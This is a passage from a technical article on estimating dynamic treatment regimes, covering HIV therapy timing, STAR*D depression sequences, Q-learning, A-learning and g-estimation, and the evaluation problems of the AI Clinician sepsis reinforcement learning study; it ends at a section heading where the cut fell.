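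Randomising the first action does not identify the value of a policy that people only partly follow. START randomised the strategy at the outset, but time-varying confounding remained because patients and doctors still decided month by month whether to keep to it. About 30% of the deferred group started earlier than the protocol specified, and the median count at starting was 408 instead of 350. *The per-protocol effect of immediate versus deferred antiretroviral therapy initiation* (Lodi, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) used the parametric g-formula to estimate what would have happened under full adherence. The estimated five-year risk was 3.2% with immediate treatment and 7.0% with deferred treatment, a difference of 3.8 points. The difference between the groups as assigned was 3.1 points, although the interval for the gap between the two estimates includes zero.

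Later follow-up shows why the timing of treatment has to be judged over a whole sequence of decisions. From 2016 both groups were on therapy for more than 94% of the time. In *Long-Term Benefits from Early Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV Infection*, Lundgren, Babiker and colleagues (2023) counted 89 further events in the immediate group and 113 in the deferred group by the end of 2021. The hazard ratio for immediate versus deferred treatment was 0.47 before 2016 and 0.79 afterwards (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.04). Starting treatment removed much of the deferred group's excess risk, but some of it appears to have remained.

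### Newer estimators for whole histories

HIV research shaped this field. In an October 2020 search, *A scoping review of studies using observational data* found 63 studies that used such data to optimise treatment regimes, 27 of them on HIV. Weighting was the most common method, used in 26 studies, followed by the parametric g-formula, used in 16.

Recent work combines the two, as the doubly robust estimator does for a single decision. Let $\hat v_k(H_k)$ be the predicted final outcome if a patient follows the regime from decision $k$ onwards, and let $W_k$ be the product of weights up to and including decision $k$. For two decisions the estimate is

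$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat v_1(H_1)+W_1\big(\hat v_2(H_2)-\hat v_1(H_1)\big)+W_2\big(Y-\hat v_2(H_2)\big)\Big].$$

Each correction compares a prediction with the one that replaces it a step later, which uses more information. Suppose an analyst of the worked example wrongly believes that a coin toss decided the later treatment as well. Weighting alone then gives an estimate of 0.86 for survival without treatment, the same as the raw comparison. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.70 if the predictions are right. It is also 0.70 if the weights are right but the analyst predicts 0.5 for everyone.

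The predictions are computed backwards from the last decision. A regression predicts the outcome from the history up to that decision, with treatment set as the regime prescribes. Another regression predicts those predictions from the history one decision earlier, and so on back to the first decision. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same recursion to evaluate a fixed policy. Longitudinal targeted minimum loss-based estimation (LTMLE) builds the weighting correction into each regression.

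*Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (Poulos, 2026) extends LTMLE to a choice among several drugs at each decision, motivated by the question of whether antipsychotic drugs differ in their effect on diabetes risk. It uses recurrent neural networks, which update a summary of the past at every step, to predict outcomes, treatments and dropout. In simulations, LTMLE was nearly unbiased both with these networks and with an ensemble of standard machine learning methods. Backward regression without the correction was substantially biased for a dynamic rule when it used the ensemble, though not when it used the networks, so a flexible learner alone does not guarantee low bias. Poulos also found that one model for the probabilities of all the drugs gave more stable inference than a separate model for each, provided the treatment model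 was a neural network.

Lai and Wager avoid the long product of weights by asking a smaller question: how would the value change if the existing policy shifted slightly in a given direction? Without discounting, their answer is

$$\Theta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\big[H^{*}_t\,\Gamma_t\big],$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of rewards from decision $t$ onwards and $H^{*}_t$ is the relative rate at which the shift changes the probability of the action taken. This generalises the policy gradient that reinforcement learning systems use to improve themselves. It has one ratio per decision, added up instead of multiplied, so the variance doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon, and it still requires no Markov state. In the worked example, raising all treatment probabilities a little gives zero at both decisions, as it should. The restriction is that a small shift in practice may say little about a radically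 different regime.

A threshold rule that doctors follow strictly poses a further problem. If every patient starts exactly when the count falls below 350, positivity fails, because the records contain no untreated patients at 340. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, rely on the chance variation in measurements. Patients just on either side of a threshold are nearly alike, yet only one side gets treated. In a problem with a single decision, comparing them is the classical regression discontinuity method. With repeated decisions, treatment also changes later measurements and hence later treatments. Ghosh and Wager therefore estimate the effect of moving the threshold $c$ slightly, expressed per additional treatment:

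$$\tau=\frac{\partial V^{Y}/\partial c}{\partial V^{A}/\partial c}.$$

Here $V^Y$ is the expected total reward and $V^A$ the expected number of treatments, both discounted over time. Moving the threshold to treat more people is worthwhile if $\tau$ exceeds the cost of one treatment. The method allows the patient's true state of health to be hidden, as in the worked example, because the recorded measurement alone determines the treatment. It was tested on a simulator of blood glucose in which a threshold triggers an intervention. With data from clinics that all start HIV treatment at 350, the method could indicate whether 360 would be better but could not settle the choice between 350 and 500.

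## Depression treatment: learning the best sequence by working backwards

The HIV analyses compared regimes that differed only in a starting threshold, so researchers could estimate the value of each one separately. In depression, a doctor usually tries an antidepressant for some weeks. If it doesn't help enough, she either switches the patient to another treatment or augments, which means adding a second treatment to the first. When each choice can depend on all the symptoms so far, there are far too many regimes to evaluate one by one, so the analyst needs a method that builds the best regime.

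Much of the evidence comes from STAR\*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression), a trial that ran at 41 clinics in the United States from 2001 to 2007. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) describes its four levels of 12 weeks each. All 4,041 patients started on citalopram, and those who did not improve enough at one level could continue to the next.

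| Level | Switch to | Add to citalopram or the current drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citalopram for everyone | |
| 2 | Sertraline, bupropion, venlafaxine or cognitive therapy | Bupropion, buspirone or cognitive therapy |
| 3 | Mirtazapine or nortriptyline | Lithium or triiodothyronine |
| 4 | Tranylcypromine, or mirtazapine with venlafaxine | |

At levels 2 and 3, patients could say whether they preferred to switch or to augment, and the investigators randomised them only among treatments they would accept. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 4.0% of patients at level 2 accepted randomisation across both medication switches and medication add-ons. Those who switched were more depressed when they entered level 2, with a mean of 20.3 on the Hamilton depression scale against 17.6 for those who augmented, and they had suffered more side effects from citalopram. The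 comparison of switching with augmenting in STAR\*D is therefore observational, although the comparison of sertraline with venlafaxine is randomised.

### Why the better first drug can be the wrong choice

Suppose patients can start on drug A or drug B. After some weeks, 50% respond to A and 40% to B. Responders to either drug stay on it and have a good final outcome with probability 0.8. Non-responders to A have a good final outcome with probability 0.3 if the doctor switches them to another drug and 0.4 if she augments A with a second drug. For non-responders to B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because B combines well with the added drug.

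A one-step bandit algorithm with early response as its reward learns to choose A. The next table gives the probability of ending well under each complete regime.

| First drug | Switch non-responders | Augment non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A first drug's value is defined only in combination with a rule for what follows it. For example, B followed by augmentation has a value of $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.7=0.74$. With the best continuation, B is better than A, at 0.74 to 0.60, but if doctors switch every non-responder, A is better, at 0.55 to 0.50.

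Separate trials can easily miss this. One trial compares A with B on early response and recommends A. Another recruits patients who failed on A and finds that augmenting beats switching. Combining the two results gives a regime worth 0.60, but nobody has observed a patient who failed on B and then received the added drug. Following the first trial's patients for longer would not necessarily help, because A still comes out ahead if their doctors switch all non-responders, as might be usual practice. Patients who volunteer for a trial after a failed treatment may also differ from the non-responders in the earlier trial, so the two trials may not describe the same population.

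### Randomising the same patient twice

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, randomises each participant among the available options at every decision point, with probabilities that may depend on her history. Sequential exchangeability therefore holds by design, and the investigators can guarantee positivity by including every option they want to compare. Here are the expected results of a SMART with 800 patients in the example, with a fair coin toss at each decision.

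| First drug | Responded | Next step | Patients | Ended well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Continue | 200 | 160 |
| A | No | Switch | 100 | 30 |
| A | No | Augment | 100 | 40 |
| B | Yes | Continue | 160 | 128 |
| B | No | Switch | 120 | 36 |
| B | No | Augment | 120 | 84 |

Responders have only one option, so the trial doesn't randomise them again. To estimate the value of "B, then augment", we count the 128 successful responders once and the 84 successful non-responders twice, because the second randomisation assigned only half the non-responders to augmentation. The result is $(128+168)/400=0.74$.

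Even a SMART has fewer patients at each later decision. *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction*, an analysis of STAR\*D patients with complete data, included 2,280 people at level 1, 731 at level 2, 188 at level 3 and 54 at level 4.

### Q-learning by backward regression

Q-learning decides the last treatment first. With $H_k$ for the history before decision $k$ and $K$ for the last decision, define

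$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_K(h,a)&=E[Y\mid H_K=h,A_K=a],\\
V_k(h)&=\max_a Q_k(h,a),\\
Q_{k-1}(h,a)&=E[V_k(H_k)\mid H_{k-1}=h,A_{k-1}=a].
\end{aligned}
$$

The Q-function $Q_k(h,a)$ is the expected final outcome for a patient with history $h$ who receives treatment $a$ at decision $k$ and the best treatment at every later decision. The optimal rule is to choose the treatment with the highest Q-value.

1. Regress the final outcome on the history and treatment at the last decision.
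2. For each patient, take the highest prediction over the treatments available to her, whichever she actually received. This number replaces her outcome.
3. Regress the new outcomes on the history and treatment one decision earlier, and continue back to the first decision.

In the 800-patient trial, augmentation is the best next step for non-responders to either drug, according to the first regression. Non-responders to A then get the value 0.4 and non-responders to B the value 0.7, while responders keep 0.8. Averaging these values by first drug gives 0.60 for A and 0.74 for B. The backward regressions in HIV research work the same way, except that they insert the treatment a given regime prescribes instead of the best one, as Q-learning does.

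In reinforcement learning, Watkins's original Q-learning (1989) updates its estimates after each observed step and usually assumes a Markov state. The statistical version fits one regression per decision to a fixed set of complete histories and, like the g-formula, needs no Markov assumption.

The method needs every Q-function to be correct. Suppose the analyst's model for the last decision assumes that augmentation has the same benefit after both drugs. Least squares then estimates the benefit at 26 percentage points, when it is really 10 after A and 40 after B. The estimated values of A and B become 0.64 and 0.70, so B still comes out ahead in this example, but by 6 points instead of 14.

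Earlier decisions raise a subtler difficulty, because the maximum bends the function that the analyst has to fit. Let $C$ be the benefit of one treatment over another at the last decision. If $C$, given what was known earlier, is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected gain from choosing well later is

$$E[\max(C,0)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s)+s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This is close to zero when $\mu$ is very negative, close to $\mu$ when it is large, and curved in between. Schulte and colleagues derive a formula of this kind to show that a correct linear model for the last decision implies a strongly nonlinear Q-function before it. A linear model at every stage, the popular choice, is then inconsistent with itself. Wang and Tom describe a remedy called interactive Q-learning, which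 models the distribution of $C$ and then computes the expectation. More flexible regressions also help, but doctors may be unwilling to follow a rule they can't interpret.

Once estimated, the rules for later stages also apply to a patient who arrives partway through, even if her earlier treatment was poor. Schulte and colleagues prove this, provided the recorded history includes everything that affected both her earlier treatment and her prospects.

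### A-learning and g-estimation

With two treatments, coded 0 and 1, any Q-function has the form

$$Q_k(h,a)=m_k(h)+a\,C_k(h).$$

Here $m_k$ is the expected outcome under treatment 0, and the contrast $C_k$ is the gain from giving treatment 1 instead. The best rule gives treatment 1 whenever $C_k(h)>0$, so $m_k$ doesn't affect the decision. Advantage learning, or A-learning, focuses on modeling the contrast, with parameters $\psi_k$, and uses only rough models of everything else.

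The usual way to fit it is g-estimation, a method due to Robins. Subtract the supposed effect of the current treatment from each treated patient's outcome. If the supposed effect is correct, what remains is, on average, the outcome under treatment 0. By exchangeability, this can't be related to the treatment received, given the history. The analyst therefore looks for the $\psi_k$ that removes any remaining association:

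$$\sum_i \lambda_k(H_{ki})\,\big(A_{ki}-\pi_k(H_{ki})\big)\big(\tilde V_{k+1,i}-A_{ki}C_k(H_{ki};\psi_k)-m_k(H_{ki})\big)=0.$$

In this equation $\pi_k$ is the propensity of treatment 1, $\lambda_k$ is a chosen vector of functions of the history, one per parameter, and $\tilde V_{k+1}$ is the outcome carried back from later decisions, which at the last decision is just $Y$. To carry the outcome back one step further, A-learning adds whatever the patient lost by not receiving the better treatment:

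$$\tilde V_k=\tilde V_{k+1}+\big(\mathbf 1\{C_k(H_k)>0\}-A_k\big)C_k(H_k).$$

For the 240 non-responders to B, augmentation is treatment 1. With the true propensity of 0.5, the equation gives a benefit of 0.4 for any constant $m$, even a wrong one. With a wrong propensity of 0.8, it still gives 0.4 if $m$ has its correct value of 0.3. If both are wrong, with a propensity of 0.8 and $m$ at 0.5, it gives 1.0, which is far too high. To carry outcomes back, the analyst then adds 0.4 to the outcomes of switched patients and leaves those of augmented patients unchanged, so both groups average 0.7.

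A-learning therefore requires a correct contrast model and either a correct propensity model or a correct $m_k$. In a SMART the propensities are known, so only the contrast model has to be correct. A poor $m_k$ then reduces precision but causes no bias, as with a poor baseline in policy-gradient methods.

G-estimation also copes better than weighting with very uneven propensities. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, compare the two for a single decision and a treatment effect that is the same for everyone. With $\sigma^2$ for the unexplained variance of the outcome and $n$ patients, the large-sample variances are

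$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,E[\operatorname{Var}(A\mid X)]}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(A\mid X)}\right]$$

for g-estimation and doubly robust weighting respectively. If half the patients have a 50% chance of treatment and the other half a 2% chance, these are $7.4\,\sigma^2/n$ and $27.5\,\sigma^2/n$. G-estimation relies mainly on the half where treatment really varied. If the effect differs between the halves and the model ignores this, the estimate is mostly about that half too.

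### Blips, regrets and advantages

Robins models these contrasts with a structural nested mean model, which has one blip function for each decision. A blip function gives the effect on the final outcome of taking one action now instead of a fixed reference action, among people with the same history. The model must also specify later treatment. In the original version, everyone receives the reference action at all later decisions, while in the version for optimal regimes, everyone receives the best treatment at those decisions.

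Murphy's regret function measures the loss from taking an action instead of the best one, when later treatment is optimal. The advantage function of reinforcement learning compares an action with the average over the actions a policy $\pi$ would take, when later decisions also follow $\pi$. In the next table, $Q^0$, $Q^*$ and $Q^\pi$ are the expected final outcomes when later decisions follow the reference action, the optimal regime and $\pi$, respectively. The last two columns apply the definitions to the first decision of the example. The reference actions are drug A and switching, and $\pi$ is the SMART's coin toss.

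| Function | Definition | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blip, reference actions later | $Q^0(h,a)-Q^0(h,0)$ | 0 | −0.05 |
| Blip, optimal treatment later | $Q^*(h,a)-Q^*(h,0)$ | 0 | 0.14 |
| Regret | $\max_{a'}Q^*(h,a')-Q^*(h,a)$ | 0.14 | 0 |
| Advantage under $\pi$ | $Q^\pi(h,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid h)Q^\pi(h,a')$ | −0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The two blips have opposite signs for the same drug because they are calculated under different assumptions about later treatment. For the optimal policy, the reinforcement learning advantage is the negative of the regret. Some statisticians use "advantage" for the regret itself, without reversing the sign, so the sign of the advantage depends on the paper's convention.

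When later treatment is optimal, the blip and the regret can be computed from each other. The regret of an action is the largest blip minus that action's blip, and the blip is the regret of the reference action minus that of the action taken. They are less interchangeable as models because, as Wang and Tom explain, taking the maximum of a smooth blip usually produces a regret with a kink. Murphy modelled the regret directly, as a positive factor multiplied by a function of the distance between the action and the best action. This form suits doses, where an analyst might assume that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best dose.

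The average outcome in any data equals the optimal value minus the sum of the average regrets at each decision. In the 800-patient trial, 59.75% of patients ended well, compared with 74% under the optimal treatment sequence. Assigning half the patients to A accounted for 7 percentage points of the difference, switching non-responders to B for 6, and switching non-responders to A for 1.25. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same identity, called the performance difference lemma, to compare two policies.

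### Accuracy of the effects and quality of the rule

Wang and Tom tested the methods on simulated patients whose CD4 count was measured at each of two treatment decisions. The best regime treats patients whose count is below 250 at the first decision and below 360 at the second. Treatment effects are linear in the count but outcomes without treatment are not, so a linear model is correct for the contrasts but not for the Q-functions. The table shows the mean estimated thresholds over 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two methods search directly for the pair of thresholds with the highest estimated value.

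| Method | First threshold (true 250) | Second threshold (true 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 199 (16) | 319 (13) |
| A-learning, $m$ set to zero | 246 (36) | 359 (18) |
| A-learning, linear $m$ | 249 (9) | 359 (9) |
| Search with weighting | 260 (79) | 390 (62) |
| Search with doubly robust estimates | 240 (61) | 362 (20) |

Q-learning gives precise but biased estimates. A-learning's estimates are close to the correct values, and a linear model for $m$ makes them much more precise, even when that model is incorrect.

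The harm to patients is still small. Schulte and colleagues ran a very similar simulation, in which the best regime gives a mean CD4 count of 1,120 after a year. The rules from Q-learning gave a mean of 1,117.1, and those from A-learning gave 1,119.9. Q-learning wrongly withheld treatment from about 4% of patients at each decision, but most of them were near the threshold, where treatment makes little difference.

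Q-learning does better when its Q-functions are correct. In a one-decision simulation with 200 patients, A-learning's mean squared error for one coefficient was 2.7 times that of Q-learning, although the A-learning rule still achieved 95% of the best possible value, compared with 97% for the Q-learning rule. When Schulte and colleagues made the outcome model badly wrong, the Q-learning rule's value was about 10% lower than the A-learning rule's. In all these simulations, A-learning had a correct contrast model, the one component that must be correct for the method to work.

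### Regimes from STAR\*D

Schulte and colleagues applied both methods to the choice between switching and augmenting at levels 2 and 3. They used data from 795 patients who entered level 2 and had complete data, of whom 330 went on to level 3. The Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS) scored symptoms from 0 to 27, with higher scores for worse depression. Patients had improved enough to stop after level 2 if their score was 5 or less, or had dropped by at least half since the start of the study. Their reward was the negative of their score at the end of level 2. For the other patients, the reward was the negative of the average of their scores at the end of levels 2 and 3.

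The level 2 model allowed the effect of switching to depend on the slope of the patient's score during citalopram treatment, where a negative slope means improvement. The level 3 model used the same effect for everyone. The table gives the estimated gains from switching, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Q-learning | A-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: reduction in final score | 1.10 (0.02 to 2.19) | 1.12 (0.03 to 2.22) |
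| Level 2: gain in reward when the slope is zero | 1.11 (0.28 to 1.94) | 0.73 (−0.18 to 1.65) |
| Level 2: change in gain per unit of slope | 1.02 (−0.08 to 2.11) | 0.44 (−0.83 to 1.72) |
| Level 2: switch if the slope is above | −1.09 | −1.66 |

Under the resulting regime, patients who were improving quickly on citalopram keep it and add another treatment, other patients switch, and everyone who reaches level 3 switches. The methods give different recommendations for patients with slopes between −1.66 and −1.09. With A-learning, neither of the level 2 estimates differs clearly from zero, so the data only weakly support any particular cutoff.

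Confounding may also explain part of the apparent benefit of switching. Patients with more side effects from citalopram tended to switch, but the models adjust only for QIDS scores and their slopes, not for side effects. If those side effects also predict later symptoms, exchangeability fails. The analysis also excludes patients who dropped out, and they may have fared differently.

*Learning Optimal Group-structured Individualized Treatment Rules with Many Treatments* instead treats the patient's preference as part of the treatment in an analysis of 1,407 patients at level 2. This produces 14 combinations and assumes that doctors can influence what future patients prefer. An analyst unwilling to assume this could treat preference as context, but would then learn only which switch or which add-on to choose.

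The choice of reward also matters. Xu and colleagues report that the STAR\*D protocol ruled out the QIDS as a research outcome because clinics used it unblinded to guide treatment. The protocol instead specified the Hamilton scale, scored by blinded assessors. When they reanalysed the level 2 add-on drugs according to the protocol, remission rates were 25.0% with bupropion and 25.8% with buspirone, compared with published rates of 39.0% and 32.9% on the self-reported QIDS. The reanalysis also excluded 124 patients, including 54 already in remission when they began the add-on. A regime optimised for QIDS scores may therefore partly reflect patients' and doctors' expectations. It may also do little for lasting recovery, since only 5% to 11% of the add-on patients reached remission and stayed in it for the following year.

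### Many covariates and longer sequences

The STAR\*D models used two or three symptom measures, but health records contain hundreds of variables, and errors in machine learning predictions based on them would bias ordinary g-estimation. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) extends the R-learner's residual regression from one decision to repeated decisions. Its basic parameter $\psi_k$ is a blip of the original kind, the effect on the final outcome of one more unit of treatment at decision $k$, with all later treatments at zero.

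For each decision $k$ and each treatment from $k$ onwards, machine learning models predict the outcome and the treatment from the history, and the analyst keeps the prediction errors:

$$\tilde Y_k=Y-E[Y\mid H_k],\qquad \tilde A_{j,k}=A_j-E[A_j\mid H_k],\quad j\ge k.$$

The effects then follow in reverse order from

$$E\Big[\Big(\tilde Y_k-\sum_{j>k}\psi_j\tilde A_{j,k}-\psi_k\tilde A_{k,k}\Big)\tilde A_{k,k}\Big]=0.$$

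At the last decision, the analyst regresses one residual on another. The analyst then works backwards, subtracting the effects of later treatments before repeating the regression at each earlier decision. As with a single decision, the predictions need cross-fitting. The equation is Neyman-orthogonal, so small prediction errors have only a second-order influence on the estimated effects. Earlier doubly robust versions of g-estimation often needed an outcome model that depended on the unknown effects, whereas here the analyst can fit all the predictions before estimating the effects.

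Lewis and Syrgkanis prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, the estimates converge at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate and have valid confidence intervals, even when there are more covariates than patients. The error can still grow exponentially with the number of decisions if chance variation in an early treatment stays strongly correlated with all later treatments, but it grows only polynomially if that correlation fades.

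*DeepBlip* (Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2025) replaces the separate regressions with neural networks that take a patient's whole history as input. One network makes the predictions needed for the residuals, and another outputs the effects for all decisions at once. Because each effect depends on the later ones, training would normally have to proceed one decision at a time. DeepBlip instead runs the second network twice in each training step and treats one set of outputs as fixed when it updates the other. Deep Q-learning similarly holds its target values fixed during an update.

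Ma and colleagues tested DeepBlip on intensive-care records with real vital signs but simulated treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Three steps ahead, DeepBlip's normalised error was 0.50, practically the same as the 0.52 of the G-transformer, a neural version of the g-formula. Ten steps ahead, the error was 0.98 for DeepBlip, 1.50 for the G-transformer, and 2.46 for the method of Lewis and Syrgkanis, refitted for each time step. These errors are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7. The simulation favours all the methods because its records contain every confounder.

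DeepBlip finds the best treatment sequence in a single pass because it assumes that the effects of successive treatments add up, given the history at the start. The depression example violates this assumption. A plan to augment non-responders adds 5 percentage points after drug A and 24 after drug B, so no single number can represent its effect.

### When two treatments are nearly equal

Backward learning also makes it hard to measure the uncertainty in the estimated values and effects. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between two treatments at the last decision and $D$ its estimate, roughly normal with standard error $s$. The regression for the previous decision uses $\max(D,0)$. By the earlier formula for the expected maximum, its average is $\delta\,\Phi(\delta/s)+s\,\varphi(\delta/s)$. If the treatments are equally good, the true maximum is zero but the average estimate is about $0.4s$.

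Suppose switching and augmenting both gave non-responders to A a 0.35 chance of ending well. With 100 patients in each group, $s$ is 6.7 percentage points, so on average the better-looking option appears 2.7 points better than it is. Half of A's patients reach this decision, so the estimated value of A is too high by 1.3 points, about half its standard error. A larger trial doesn't reduce this ratio, because the bias and the standard error both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. A confidence interval around the estimate therefore stays off-centre at every sample size.

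The cause is the kink in $\max(x,0)$, which has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right. The standard theory of confidence intervals approximates an estimator by a straight line near the true value, and no straight line fits at the kink. The error in $\max(D,0)$ is approximately normal when $\delta$ is well above zero, but at $\delta=0$ it is a normal variable with its negative values set to zero. Statisticians call such estimators nonregular. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how the estimate varies, also fails because it centres its samples on the observed $D$, which is almost never exactly zero even when $\delta=0$.

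The problem doesn't affect the last decision, because its estimate doesn't depend on a maximum. *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression*, a Q-learning reanalysis of another trial, reports bootstrap intervals for the choice between bupropion and paroxetine at its second stage, where the problem doesn't arise. Intervals for earlier decisions are more doubtful. In STAR\*D, the interval for switching at level 3 starts at 0.02, so a tie there is quite possible, and the level 2 intervals may be less reliable than they look.

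Some remedies shrink small differences before taking the maximum. Moodie and Richardson set the difference to zero when a test cannot distinguish it from zero. Chakraborty, Murphy and Strecher reduce it gradually, and Song and colleagues build a penalty into the regression. These methods lower the bias near a tie but can distort effects that are small and real. Laber and colleagues leave the estimate alone and widen the interval to protect coverage. For patients whose estimated difference is close to zero, they take the worst case over nearby values. An analyst can also bootstrap with samples much smaller than the dataset. The noise in these samples is large compared with the error in $D$, so they reproduce the kink more faithfully. Fixing the regime in advance avoids the maximum, as does learning it on one part of the data and evaluating it on the rest.

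The same bias has long affected Q-learning in reinforcement learning, where it is called overestimation. The algorithm's target contains the maximum of several noisy value estimates, which tends to be too high, and each update passes part of the excess back to earlier states. The bias grows with the number of options. When all actions are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by an average of 0.56 standard errors of a single action's estimate with two actions, and 1.35 with seven, the number of options at STAR\*D's level 2. An early action can therefore look attractive just because it leads to a state with many similar options and few observations. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates from different experience and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. This removes the upward bias but can make the values too low,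 because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one.

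## Sepsis in intensive care: what long horizons do to the evidence

Patients in the depression trial faced at most a few treatment choices over most of a year, while a patient in intensive care may need a new decision every few hours. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can do harm, and doctors vary widely in how they balance the two.

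### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, used reinforcement learning to search for a better dosing policy. They trained the policy, called the AI Clinician, on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive care units in the United States. For each patient, they took 48 variables over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis and divided this time into 4-hour steps, giving at most 18 decisions.

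1. Group the patients' measurements at each step into 750 clusters and treat each cluster as a state. Add two final states, death and discharge.
2. Sort the fluid volume and the vasopressor dose at each step into five levels each, one for no drug and four for increasing doses. Together they give 25 actions.
3. Count how often each action led from one state to another, and drop any transition seen fewer than five times.
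4. Assign a reward of 100 to patients who were alive after 90 days and −100 to those who died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.
5. Compute the policy with the highest expected reward in this Markov decision process.

Komorowski and colleagues repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the model whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients. They evaluated policies with self-normalised inverse propensity weighting, which reinforcement learning researchers call weighted importance sampling. In the other hospitals, where they had to use deaths in hospital as the outcome, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

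The size of this gain is a reason for caution. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so a gap of 27.6 points corresponds to roughly 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, when only 16.4 per 100 had died in hospital. The policy would have had to prevent most of those deaths by adjusting two treatments that doctors already used.

The paper also reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommended. For vasopressors, the two doses matched 58% of the time. But doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the AI Clinician recommended none 70% of the time, so they must have agreed on none at least 53% of the time. That accounts for more than 90% of the matches, and patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill.

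### A policy of giving no drugs

Jeter and colleagues published a critique in 2019, using their own model and 5,366 of the Boston patients. In most of their runs, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the weighting discards everyone who received a drug, and so evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

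For example, suppose half the patients are mildly ill, with 95% survival, and half are severely ill, with 60% survival. At each step, doctors withhold both drugs from a mild patient with probability 0.9 and from a severe one with probability 0.3. Over 18 steps, 15% of mild patients never receive a drug, but fewer than one in a billion severe patients go without. Everyone in the data who followed the zero-drug policy is therefore mildly ill, and the self-normalised estimate of survival is 95%, well above the actual 77.5%. Plain weighting gives 47.5%, because the weights add up to only half the number of patients. Self-normalising removes this shortfall, which would otherwise indicate that untreated severe patients are missing from the data.

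The reply therefore explains the strange result, but it also acknowledges that the evaluation method can give a policy a high score because of the kind of patient whose treatment it matches. Even if a policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, a weaker form of this bias could still affect its score.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of how patients respond. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and found a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces outcomes under the policy that generated the data, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts outcomes under a different policy. They answered the objection that rewarding survival ignores blood pressure by saying that treatments which improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival. They accepted that 4-hour steps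 are coarse and stressed that the system was a proof of concept that needed prospective testing.

In January 2019, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, published guidelines for such studies. They urged researchers to ask whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the doctors, and how many patients the evaluation effectively relied on.

### Why the weights collapse

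The weight of a patient's whole history is a product with one factor per decision. Suppose doctors toss a coin to choose between two actions at each of 18 decisions, and a new policy always picks the same action in a given state. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is $1/2^{18}$, or one in 262,144. Among 17,083 patients, the expected number of matches is 0.07. If the policy's true survival rate is 80%, plain weighting estimates it as exactly zero in about 95% of samples and above 1,500% in the rest.

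Policies closer to the doctors' own do better. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the doctors' probability at decision $t$. If the ratios at different decisions are independent, the mean squared weight is the product of the mean squared ratios:

$$E[W^2]=\prod_{t=1}^{T}E[\rho_t^2],\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i W_i)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{E[W^2]}.$$

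Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. In the table, doctors still toss a coin, and the new policy picks its preferred action with the stated probability at each of 18 decisions.

| Probability of preferred action | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size from 17,083 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8,400 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 308 |
| 0.9 | 7,400 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 0.07 |

The AI Clinician always recommends a single action, so one disagreement with the doctor would have given a patient a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. This avoids weights of zero but adds hardly any information. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, the ratio for a disagreement is still about 2,400 times smaller than the ratio for an agreement, for actions that doctors choose equally often.

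They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is evidence that the recommendations are not wildly unusual, but they are still hard to evaluate. Even if doctors agreed with the policy 50% of the time at every step, almost no patients would have been treated according to it throughout.

### A doubly robust estimate, one decision at a time

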